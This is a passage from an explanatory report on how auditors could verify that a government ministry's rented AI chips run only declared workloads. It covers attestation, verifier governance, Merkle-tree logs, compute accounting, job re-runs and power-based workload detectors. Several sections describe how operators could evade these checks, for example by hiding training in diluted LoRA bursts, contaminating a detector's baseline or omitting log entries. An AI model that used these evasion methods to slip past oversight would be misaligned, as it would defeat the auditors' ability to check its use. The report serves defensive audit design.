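Relying on the provider to prevent physical attacks makes some sense when a hospital rents servers, since the provider has guards and a reputation to protect, but much less if the ministry owns the building or its soldiers guard the door. The party under suspicion then controls physical access to the servers, and the vendors say physical attacks are the one thing they can't defend against. The relying party couldn't tell a forged report from a real one, and the only likely witnesses would be guards and technicians who may work for the ministry.

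*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state couldn't plausibly tamper with thousands of chips one by one. That is some reassurance for a rule about enormous training runs, but the ministry wouldn't need to tamper with thousands. The 28 or so unaccounted-for chips in the earlier example would fit in four servers, and someone with a stolen key might not need to open even that many. An auditor could make this harder by requiring a different processor certificate from each of the 125 servers and checking the certificates against the inventory.

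The paper's proposed standard is *tamper evidence*, meaning an attack may succeed but leaves traces that an inspector can find later. The idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Some designs go further and put the chip in an enclosure that erases its secrets or permanently disables it when someone breaks in. As far as the published proposals show, nobody sells such an enclosure for AI chips yet, and reaching a high standard could take several years.

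Ruiloba Portilla lists remedies including tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors check on site, and locked enclosures around whole servers. Inspectors could also follow a random sample of chips from the factory onwards, and examine a data centre during construction to rule out hidden rooms. None of these remedies is complete. Sophisticated attackers may get around the cameras, and inspecting construction does little for a building that already exists.

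Ordinary inspections are possible now, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. An auditor could seal the ministry's 125 servers and return without warning to check the seals. The most demanding audits in the literature add destructive tests of sample hardware, but their proponents don't think these are feasible yet. For the ministry, it would probably help more if the provider guarded the site and let ministry staff in only with an escort. A military agency might refuse both conditions, in which case the auditor should treat its attestations as much weaker evidence.

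### Who governs the verifier

Even with sealed machines, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority, because everyone who relies on either may accept something false. It distinguishes between the organisation that operates the hardware, the one that runs the verification service, and the *tenant*, which writes the rules for judging evidence. A cloud provider often fills the first two roles.

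The consortium expects that the machine being checked and the relying party will typically belong to the same tenant. That is reasonable for a customer protecting its own data, but the ministry would be writing the rules used to check its own machines. The simplest correction is to make the auditor the tenant, or at least to require the auditor's approval for every change.

Some of the consortium's requirements would help such an auditor. The service must apply the tenant's current rules and keep a tamper-evident history of rules, keys and decisions. The history has to show who approved or applied each change and which rules produced each decision. If an official added the hash of an unapproved program to the rules on Friday night and removed it on Monday morning, the rules would look fine on Monday afternoon, but the history would show the changes and the official's name.

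A verification service can run inside a TEE and attest its own software to the tenant, which reduces the need to trust whoever operates its hardware. But its own attestation and the ones it checks may depend on the same chip maker's keys, so this doesn't help if those keys can't be trusted.

The consortium also recognises that a cloud provider that serves as verifier might act maliciously and undo the protection its customers are paying for. It suggests using a separate verifier isolated from the provider, using a decentralised verifier, or auditing the provider's own service closely and continuously. All three are meant to guard against a malicious provider. If the concern is a government's conduct, a separate company may be no more independent than the provider, because the same government may have power over both.

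### Can a state be bound by a company's keys?

A ministry is only one part of the state, and it may have no legal power to make a company accept a false measurement. If so, the company can refuse, and a court may support the refusal. The company can then use its control of the keys to restrain the ministry, or a unit that has exceeded its orders. Even an official who could obtain a secret order might hesitate, because the company's lawyers and engineers would learn of it and some record would remain.

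A government willing to use or change the law might order a company to approve another hash, sign a false result or hand over a key, and forbid it to tell anyone. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, and concludes that an unexplained hash has no meaningful value in that case. Publishing the software would help outsiders notice a bad build, but it wouldn't expose a false signature that a chip maker had been ordered to produce. A company's keys therefore can't reliably constrain a government that can legally command the company and keep the command secret.

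Keys held abroad are harder for the ministry's government to reach, but they give another government influence over the ministry. Most of the companies involved are American. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that chip-importing countries will resist controls that concentrate power in chip-producing countries. A foreign company could also be under secret orders from its own government.

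This is the main argument for spreading the decision among several verifiers. A court-appointed auditor, a data protection authority and an organisation in another country might each check the same evidence, and the key server might release the transcription model's key only if two of them accept it. If *m* of *n* verifiers must accept, a false approval needs *m* of them to be dishonest or coerced, and *n* − *m* + 1 can block an honest ministry. Requiring all three to accept would make a false approval harder, but any one of them could then stop the helpline transcription.

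The choice of rule also affects how often outages block approval. If each verifier works 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three are available 97 per cent of the time, and at least two are available 99.97 per cent of the time. Over the ministry's 720 hours, requiring all three would mean roughly 21 hours without approval, compared with 13 minutes if any two are enough. The two-of-three rule seems better for a public service, though it gives less protection against coercion if two of the verifiers are in the same country.

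Using several verifiers doesn't remove their shared dependence on the chip maker. If Intel certifies a false key, all three verifiers will accept the same false report. NVIDIA's separate keys don't solve this, because its report doesn't identify the program the ministry is running. The verifiers would need other evidence, such as inspections or independent checks on the hardware inventory.

Nobody seems close to running such an arrangement between governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a related idea, in which several parties must approve a large training run, as speculative. It found no prototype and no settled answer to who the parties should be or what happens when one doesn't respond. Judging evidence from a transcription service is less ambitious than approving a training run. The MITRE design would also let the verifiers see signed verdicts instead of raw evidence,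 but they would then have to trust the appraiser inside the machine. A welfare ministry might accept a foreign verifier on those terms, but an intelligence agency probably wouldn't. The agency may agree to nothing more than a group of domestic bodies answering to different branches of the state.

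## How workload logs are recorded and protected from alteration

Attestation can show an auditor which program the ministry's servers loaded, but not how long it ran, who started it or where the recordings came from, so the auditor also needs logs. No single layer of a cloud normally captures everything a full workload log should contain, so somebody has to combine records from several layers.

### What each layer of the cloud records

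Heim and colleagues rate record keeping by providers as highly feasible, partly because it doesn't require them to inspect anyone's work. For the ministry's transcription service, the main records would be these:

| Layer | What it would show | Who writes it | Who can read it | Does confidential computing hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and administrative actions | Which ministry account rented the servers, changed access rights or switched off logging | The provider's management software | The provider and the ministry's administrators | No |
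| Billing and metering | The 720,000 chip-hours, the dates and the amount of storage | The provider | The provider and the ministry | No |
| Virtual-machine events | When each virtual machine started and stopped, and on which server | The provider's hypervisor and management software | The provider, and the ministry for most events on its own machines | No |
| Chip telemetry | How busy and how hot the chips were, and how much power they drew | The chips, their driver and the server's sensors | The provider reads the sensors, and the ministry reads its chips' counters | Partly: power and temperature stay visible, but detailed counters may not |
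| Network flows | Which addresses exchanged data with the servers, when and how much | The provider's network equipment | The provider, and the ministry if it turns the feature on | No, though encryption hides the content |
| Application records | Which recordings the program transcribed, and perhaps the transcripts | The ministry's own program | The ministry and anyone it admits | Yes, if the program encrypts them before they leave the TEE |

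An administrative log would show, for example, that a certain account started 125 virtual machines on the first of the month and later switched off a category of logging. The second entry might interest an auditor most. However, the log identifies an account, not necessarily the person or unit using it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6 per cent of organisations run their AI agents on shared keys, the secret codes with which programs log in. If the helpline team and an intelligence unit used the same key, an auditor couldn't tell from the log which of them had acted.

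Network flow records are probably the most useful records the provider writes. Audio arriving only from the helpline's archive is consistent with the ministry's account, while the ministry would need to explain a large upload from an interception agency's network. But the ministry could defeat this check by first copying the intercepted calls into the helpline's archive.

Application records bring the auditor closest to answering their question. They would include users' prompts and the model's outputs for a chatbot, and recordings and transcripts for the ministry. They are also the most intrusive to collect. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model, unlike monitoring a training run, directly affects users' privacy.

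The ministry therefore writes the records that reveal most about the purpose of the work, leaving the provider to write those that reveal least. Confidential computing further limits what the provider can learn by hiding the application records from it. A ministry with something to hide could supply an orderly but entirely false application log.

### Application records without the content

One way to narrow the gap is to have the attested program write the record itself, inside the TEE. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the system produces a timestamped bundle, signed inside the TEE, that contains a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, a measurement of the model and scoring rules,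 and the evaluation itself. With the bundle and a tamper-evident log kept outside the TEE, an auditor can tell whether someone swapped the model, altered the submission or changed a score afterwards.

For each call, the ministry's program could similarly log the recording's length, the time, the program's measurement, and hashes of the recording and the transcript. An auditor could learn from the log how many calls the program transcribed and how long they were, without hearing any of them. Since the logging code is part of the measured program, the ministry couldn't remove it without changing the measurement.

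If an intercepted recording later leaked, the auditor could hash it and look for a match in the log. A match would be strong evidence that the ministry had transcribed that file. Finding no match would be very weak evidence that the ministry hadn't transcribed the recording, because converting it to another audio format changes its hash.

Missing records would also be easier to detect in the grant system than in the ministry's. Applicants know they applied, so they can complain to an appeals board if their bundle is missing, but the people on the intercepted calls don't know that a record should exist. Bicakci claims only that the declared system processed the declared input, and leaves it to other checks to establish whether the evaluation was fair.

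### Hash chains

Once an entry exists, someone may want to change it. The simplest protection is a *hash chain*, which applies the formula of the processors' start-up registers to log entries. The log's operator, who might be the provider or the ministry, begins with a fixed value C₀. For each new entry, numbered n, the operator computes:

Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ || H(entryₙ))

Suppose a log entry shows a job starting at 02:10, and an official later changes the time to 09:10 so that it falls within office hours. This changes the chain's value at that entry and every later one, so an auditor who had already saved the latest value would see the difference. Deleting an entry or swapping two would have the same effect.

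The drawback is that proofs are long. To show that an entry belongs to the chain, the operator has to supply the chain's value just before it and the hashes of all the entries after it. For the first entry in a log of 1,048,576, the proof includes 1,048,575 later hashes, or about 34 megabytes at 32 bytes each. Sending that much data once is manageable, but it becomes awkward if an auditor wants to query entries regularly.

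### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, arranges hashes so that the proofs are short. The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This last hash is the *root*. A log with four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, has this tree:

p = H(a || b)

q = H(c || d)

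root = H(p || q)

An *inclusion proof* shows that one entry is in the log. To prove that the third entry is there, the operator gives the auditor the entry itself and two hashes, d and p. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, and combines p with q to get the root. If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log in exactly this form, because nobody can feasibly construct a different entry that leads to the same root. The auditor has not needed to see the other three entries. (Real systems also label the hashes of entries differently from the hashes of pairs, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

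An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so a proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The ministry's 125 servers would fill a log of this size in 30 days if each wrote an entry roughly every five minutes. An auditor could pick 1,000 entries at random and receive 640 kilobytes of proofs, plus the entries themselves.

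### Consistency proofs

The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last visit. A *consistency proof* shows that the new log begins with all the entries from the old one, in the same order.

Suppose the auditor last saw the log when it had three entries. The third was not yet paired with another, so the old root was H(p || c). The log now has a fourth entry, and the new root is H(p || H(c || d)). The operator sends p, c and d. The auditor recomputes the old root from p and c and compares it with the saved copy, then recomputes the new root from all three hashes. Because the same p and c produce both roots, the first three entries can't have changed.

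These proofs are also short. A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, whatever the log's size at the auditor's last visit. If the log was exactly half as long then, one hash is enough.

### Why outsiders must keep the signed summary

Both kinds of proof depend on a root that the auditor already has, but the operator computes that root. If nobody else has kept a copy, the operator can change an entry, rebuild the whole tree and present the new root as the original. All later proofs would then succeed. The rebuild is quick, because an ordinary computer can hash a million short entries in a few seconds.

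To prevent this, the operator regularly signs a summary containing the root, the number of entries and the time, and sends it to outside *witnesses*. A summary might take 112 bytes: 32 for the root, 16 for the count and the time, and 64 for the signature. At one an hour, a witness would have 720 summaries after the ministry's 30 days, or about 81 kilobytes. The witness doesn't have to store the log or be able to read it.

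Even when people keep copies, the operator can show them different logs. The ministry's inspector might receive summaries of a log without the night-time jobs, while the provider's billing department sees the real one. Each log would grow consistently and pass every check its audience makes. The witnesses therefore have to compare what they receive. In a common arrangement, each witness checks a consistency proof against the last summary it accepted and then adds its signature. The auditor rejects any summary with too few witness signatures, for instance fewer than two. If two summaries have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signature on both is proof of cheating that anyone can check.

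Witnesses protect an entry only after a summary has covered it. With hourly summaries, an operator has up to an hour to alter a new entry unnoticed. Shorter intervals reduce that time, but they also show the witnesses more precisely when the machines are busy, which an intelligence agency may consider secret. The operator could hide this by adding blank entries so that the log always grows at the same rate. The witnesses also have to be independent of each other and of the operator. As with verifiers, this is hard to arrange when one government has power over all of them.

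A Merkle tree also lets an operator delete the text of old entries. As long as the operator keeps each deleted entry's 32-byte hash, the proofs for other entries still work. The hashes for the ministry's entire log take up only 34 megabytes, so the operator has little reason to discard them.

### Unaltered is not the same as complete

All of this protects a log's *integrity*, meaning nobody has changed what the operator recorded. The auditor also cares about *completeness*, meaning the operator recorded everything. Suppose four servers transcribe intercepted calls on Tuesday night and no entry is logged. The tree is still valid, the witnesses sign the summary, and the inclusion and consistency proofs succeed. The cryptography can't detect the omission because it checks only entries that were logged.

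The tree can't detect a false entry either. If the ministry labels a batch of intercepted calls "helpline, week 2", the tree will preserve that label. This still has some value, because the ministry can't change its account after an investigation begins, and an official might hesitate to put a lie in a permanent record.

Incomplete logs are also normal in honest organisations, which makes dishonest gaps harder to recognise. Logs are expensive to store, so administrators thin them out. Industrial Cyber's *NSA urges cloud service providers to prioritize security through effective logging practices* describes guidance from the US National Security Agency that recommends filtering and sampling to keep the volume manageable. According to the guidance, a provider's policy or prices may also limit how long it keeps logs. FINOS's *CCC Logging*, a catalogue of features from a financial-industry software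 foundation, includes both the ability to filter and transform records as they arrive and storage that prevents unauthorised changes. A customer could use both at once, in which case the storage would protect only the records left after filtering.

Which logs exist can even depend on the customer's subscription. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would expand cloud logging for public bodies whatever their licence tier. Some of those logs had previously not been available to every customer.

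Even a log that covers every server may be of little use. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* summarises CISA's warning that records may arrive too late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or consist of summaries that are inadequate for an investigation. CISA also advises against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in the analysis system that processed it. For the ministry, this suggests hashing each record where it originates, before it is filtered.

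The TEE could also number the entries, so that a missing number would reveal an entry that somebody dropped on its way to the log. Finding a job that ran outside the logging program would still require evidence from outside the log, such as a count of all available chip-hours.

### What US federal rules require

Governments already require extensive logging on their own systems. In the United States, the main rule for civilian agencies used to be *M-21-31* (2021), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It followed the SolarWinds hack, after which several agencies turned out to lack the logs they needed to investigate it, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). Agencies have kept more logging data since then.

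In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with memorandum M-26-14. He wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The old rules required agencies to keep priority logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, as Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* explains. Now logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year after they are created, although other records laws may require longer. If a journalist revealed the ministry's Tuesday-night job two years later, an agency under the new minimum might already have lawfully deleted the logs.

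M-26-14 covers systems that an agency owns and those that others operate for it, so it would apply to a civilian agency's rented cloud servers. It requires logs that identify the account behind each operation, the network addresses involved, changes to access rights, and the data that someone opened, altered or destroyed. Some of this would help an auditor check whether a system was used only as permitted. For instance, a record of access to data might show that the transcription service had opened an archive of intercepted calls.

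The memorandum also sets maturity levels, and agencies must reach Level 3, "Advanced", within 320 days of CISA publishing its detailed guidance. CISA published it in August 2026, so the deadline is about July 2027. At Level 3, an agency's central inventory must include 90 per cent of a system's equipment, and the required logs must be available for 90 per cent of the equipment in the inventory, or 81 per cent of the whole system. If the ministry's 125 servers were the whole system, it could meet the target with 113 servers in the inventory and logs from 102 of them. The remaining 23 servers contain 184 chips, which could supply 132,480 chip-hours in the month without appearing in any required log. The target is therefore far too loose for showing that no prohibited job ran, though it may be reasonable for finding hackers, who usually leave traces on more than one machine.

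Level 3 also requires agencies to encrypt their logs and have them "regularly hashed for veracity". The memorandum doesn't require anyone outside the agency to hold the hashes, so an agency that keeps both the log and its hashes can change the log and compute new hashes to match. The hashes therefore protect the log from an intruder or a careless employee but do little to protect it from the agency's own leadership.

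Cloud providers have further duties under FedRAMP, the programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes the current rules as a major overhaul that replaces much of the earlier documentation. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) requires providers to use "centralized, tamper-resistant logging", maintain a list of the event types they log, and keep reviewing the logs. FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) also requires them to log modifications to their own services. An auditor could use those records to see when the provider changed something underneath the ministry's virtual machines. None of these rules requires a Merkle tree or an outside witness, and storage that administrators can't overwrite might well satisfy them.

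These rules mostly serve the agency's own security staff. The stated aims of Vought's memorandum are to spot suspicious activity as it happens and to investigate break-ins afterwards. The logs must be readily available to the agency's top security operations centre. CISA and the FBI can request them after a known or suspected compromise, but the memorandum gives no such right to courts, parliamentary committees or the people whose data the agency holds, who would have to rely on any powers they have under other laws. The staff who read the logs are looking for intruders, so an official who uses a valid account to run a job their superiors ordered would probably not trigger an alert, even if the job were illegal.

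M-26-14 also exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A civilian ministry that runs a helpline would therefore have to meet the public logging standard, while the agencies best able to intercept calls in bulk could be mostly exempt. The Defense Department has its own requirements for cloud providers, which have traditionally added security controls to FedRAMP's, but these too are mainly meant to keep intruders out.

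## Checking that the log accounts for all the work

An auditor who suspects that the log omits a job needs evidence from outside the log. That evidence can come from the chips' running time, their power use, the data traffic in and out of the building, or running the declared jobs again. Researchers have proposed checks based on each of these, mostly so that states can verify that a rival isn't secretly training a very large AI model. The checks suit the ministry's case less well, because transcribing a great many calls takes little computing, and because transcribing an intercepted call takes the same computation as transcribing a helpline call.

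### Adding up the chip-hours

Heim and colleagues define *compute accounting* as estimating how much computing a customer has used. Baker and colleagues use the term for the further step of comparing that total with the declared jobs to see what is left over. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre would then argue that it has complied. It would keep a register of what its chips did, let someone verify the register, and show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

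The total is fairly easy to establish. The auditor counts the chips, and electricity meters on each server's supply show when they were running. It is harder to work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one version of the check:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves. It can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. For transcription, the auditor can use a simpler version:

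chip-hours accounted for = hours of audio / transcription speed

Suppose one chip running the ministry's program transcribes 200 hours of audio in an hour. If the ministry declares 141 million hours of audio, that accounts for about 705,600 chip-hours, or 98 per cent of the 720,000 it rented.

The auditor should first ask where so much audio came from. A helpline with 10,000 operators, each on the phone for 150 hours a month, would take nearly eight years to record it. The ministry may have a backlog that large, but if it doesn't, the auditor has found the problem with simple arithmetic and without any sensors. Baker and colleagues treat such plausibility checks as a supplement to stronger methods, but they may be among the more valuable checks for rules about how computing power is used.

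The rest of the calculation depends on the transcription speed. If the program runs at 250 times real-time speed and the ministry declares 200, a fifth of the chip-hours it attributes to the helpline are free for other work. An auditor who wants to account for 98 per cent of the chip-hours therefore has to know the speed to within about 2 per cent. That is difficult because the slowdown from confidential mode alone can vary by much more. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the software is highly efficient, which leaves less room for cheating. An honest ministry with badly tuned software might then fail to account for all its chip-hours, so they also suggest offering it technical help.

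A dishonest ministry could also inflate its declared work. It might list the same recordings twice, or submit a program padded with pointless calculations that it never carried out. Checking for duplicate hashes would catch the simplest double counting. Padding is harder to detect, because someone has to examine the code and recognise that the calculations serve no purpose.

Sensors can supply some of the missing information. An auditor could estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, although power also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a method for when nobody trusts the chip's own readings, which is to run test tasks and infer how busy the chip already is from their timing and memory behaviour. This might reveal that a supposedly idle chip is doing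 work, but not what the work is.

### What the last 2 per cent could do

Suppose the accounting succeeds and the auditor verifies 98 per cent of the chip-hours. The remaining 14,400 may or may not be a problem, depending on the rule. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes to have high-impact capabilities, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the remainder amounts to:

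14,400 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

This is about 1/480 of the threshold, so an inspector looking for a training run of that size could stop there. The inspector could have ruled out such a run without this check, because all 720,000 chip-hours together provide only about a tenth of the threshold.

At 200 times real-time speed, however, the same 14,400 chip-hours can transcribe 2.9 million hours of calls. If the average call lasts three minutes, that is about 58 million conversations, or one for every person in a fairly large country. More accurate accounting helps only gradually:

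| Share of chip-hours verified | Chip-hours left | Operations available for training | Hours of calls they could transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 144 million |
| 98% | 14,400 | 2 × 10²² | 2.9 million |
| 99.9% | 720 | 1 × 10²¹ | 144,000 |
| 99.99% | 72 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 14,400 |

To limit the ministry to 1,000 hours of hidden transcription, the auditor would have to account for all but five of the 720,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues think that external sensors and similar devices suit situations where a small fraction of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. That is true of a rule about large training runs, because a hidden run below some size doesn't matter. It isn't true of a rule against transcribing intercepted calls, because even the amount of transcription in the last row of the table would be a scandal.

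Methods built to rule out large training runs therefore work poorly for enforcing rules on use. Some deliberately allow ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that the groups can't train a large model together but can still use a finished model to answer text requests. Using a finished model is called *inference*. Transcription is also inference, and the ministry's servers don't need to exchange data with each other, so such a limit would probably do little to restrain the ministry's transcription.

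### Re-running a random sample

Compute accounting assumes that the declared jobs happened. The auditor can test this by rerunning some of them. The ministry first uses a tamper-evident log to commit to a list of jobs. The auditor then picks jobs at random, and for each one the ministry supplies the recording, the program, the model and the settings. The auditor repeats the job on a computer it trusts and compares the new transcript with the declared one. For AI training, the auditor would instead check whether training from one saved copy of the model produces the next saved copy.

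The chance of catching a violation follows from a short calculation. If a fraction *p* of the jobs would fail the check, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An auditor needs about 3/*p* random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one prohibited job, where *p* is the fraction of jobs that are prohibited. This holds however long the log is, provided the check recognises prohibited jobs. The auditor needs about 300 checks if 1 per cent of jobs are prohibited, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of 3,200 checks, which detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent probability.

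Sampling is therefore likely to catch a routine practice but miss a rare one. If helpline calls last ten minutes on average, the ministry's declared audio comes to almost 850 million calls. If one in 10,000 of those were an intercepted call, there would be about 85,000 of them, and the auditor would have to make 30,000 checks for a good chance of finding even one. If the ministry had added just ten calls by one journalist, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the log for a similar chance.

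A bigger problem is that re-running a job doesn't reveal an intercepted call, because the program produces the same transcript the second time and the job passes. The re-run shows only that this program turned this recording into this transcript, so a person or another program still has to decide whether the recording came from the helpline. If that person or program recognises intercepted calls only half the time, the auditor needs 600 checks instead of 300. A person checking the original sample of 300 would listen to 50 hours of citizens' conversations, and 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours.

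The auditor also can't sample a job that isn't on the list, so re-running has to be combined with accounting. The accounting is only as reliable as the re-runs. A ministry might declare transcripts it had produced a year earlier and use this month's chip-hours for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest making the outputs depend on a value that the auditor supplies at the time, so that the ministry couldn't have computed them earlier. They also suggest requiring the ministry to reproduce intermediate steps of the calculation, but they concede that nobody yet knows which combination of such requirements would rule out every forgery.

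### When honest re-runs disagree

Re-running a job is useful as a check only if honest jobs pass, but AI models often give slightly different results each time. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes the variation between runs of language models to this effect. An AI chip adds up many numbers in parallel, in an order that may depend on which other requests it is handling.

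The rounding errors are tiny, but a language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, an error can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares models' accuracy across 12 configurations and three levels of numerical precision, and points out that users often can't control the relevant hardware factors.

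Engineers can try to remove the variation. The system in *LLM-42* generates text in the usual way, checks it with the arithmetic in a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. *Vosti* (2026) counts a system as deterministic only if the same model, settings, prompt and sampling state always give results that match to the last bit. Its software uses an automated prover to show that selected calculations meet this standard. *EigenAI* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own verification service, explains that if honest runs always match exactly, even one differing bit shows that something is wrong, but if they sometimes differ, the parties can argue about every discrepancy. An operator may not need special software for this. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, many existing systems already give exact matches if the hardware, the software and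 the group of requests processed together stay the same, so the operator would have to log all of these.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for the variation instead of removing it. The operator and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the declared text to predict each next token, then measures how far the declared tokens depart from the predictions. This exposed models that had been compressed to four bits per number, a common way to save computing. Within 300 tokens, the method had an AUC above 0.999, meaning that it would almost always rate a compressed model's output as more suspicious than an honest model's. It adds no work for the operator, because the output itself is the evidence.

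If the ministry declared the full speech-recognition model but ran a compressed one, it would probably finish early and have chip-hours to spare. This method might detect the substitution from a couple of minutes of transcript. Karvonen and colleagues worked on language models, but their method seems likely to carry over to speech recognition, at least for models that also produce their transcripts token by token.

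### Reading the power supply

An auditor might also try to recognise a job from outside, using measurements of power, memory use or network activity. A program learns from measurements of known jobs, then labels new measurements, usually as training, inference or something other than AI. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that such programs had reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of AI model. But they warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

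Newer experiments include operators who try to hide what they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used more than 100 hours of readings from chips' built-in sensors, including readings from 59 disguised training jobs. Its classifier averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty families of disguise, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), but its detection rate fell to 42.6 per cent on the hardest one. In that disguise, called diluted LoRA, the operator trains a small add-on to a model in short bursts between ordinary requests.

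Built-in sensors report through software that the operator controls, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones recorded during permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Training stands out because the chip's power draw dips regularly, when it pauses its heavy calculation to update the model.

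They then tried four disguises, each of which cut the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector trained without examples of the disguise being tested caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss new methods. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only permitted work on an H200 and flagging anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for each of the ministry's 1,000 chips, the auditor would receive about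 82,000 false alarms in the month. One alarm is far too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, so an auditor would want a better estimate before relying on the method.

The recording of permitted work is also a weak point, because it has to be made on the operator's own chip. Kimpson mixed 18 five-second stretches of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one type of hidden training completely, without raising extra alarms that might have revealed the fault. An operator who secretly ran 90 seconds of training during the set-up could disable part of the monitoring for as long as that threshold stayed in use. The test used one chip, a small model and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector, so a determined state might well be better at hiding training.

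Even perfect power measurements would probably not distinguish the ministry's helpline calls from intercepted calls, because both would count as inference and the intercepted calls would match the recording of permitted work. The measurements could still show that the ministry was using chips it had declared idle or training a model to recognise particular voices.

### Recording the traffic in and out

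The recordings have to enter the data centre and the transcripts have to leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between a group of AI machines and the outside world. The device would hash everything that passes through, so that an auditor could later ask what any part of it was.

In the basic design, the device handles traffic inside the building, where internet encryption no longer hides it. An operator might conceal messages in details such as the port numbers in each packet's header, so one component overwrites these with random values. The operator and the auditor generate the values jointly, and each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.

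Another component hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the original data. Both sides can timestamp the hashes on arrival. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to produce matching data and replay the job in a separate secure facility. If enough jobs pass this check, the operator can't have had much capacity left for anything else.

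The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, to give each side a copy of what the other side's components send, so it doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. The operator can confirm that only hashes go to the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered them. This avoids much of the dependence on chip makers that weakens attestation. But the design assumes that the gateway is the only way in or out, so others must ensure that the building has no hidden cable or radio transmitter.

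The evidence so far is mostly estimates. A software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a typical link at the edge of a data centre can carry. Nobody has validated the complete design in hardware, but the paper argues that the individual parts already work at full speed in other systems. It estimates that an operator using 100,000 chips to answer text requests would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

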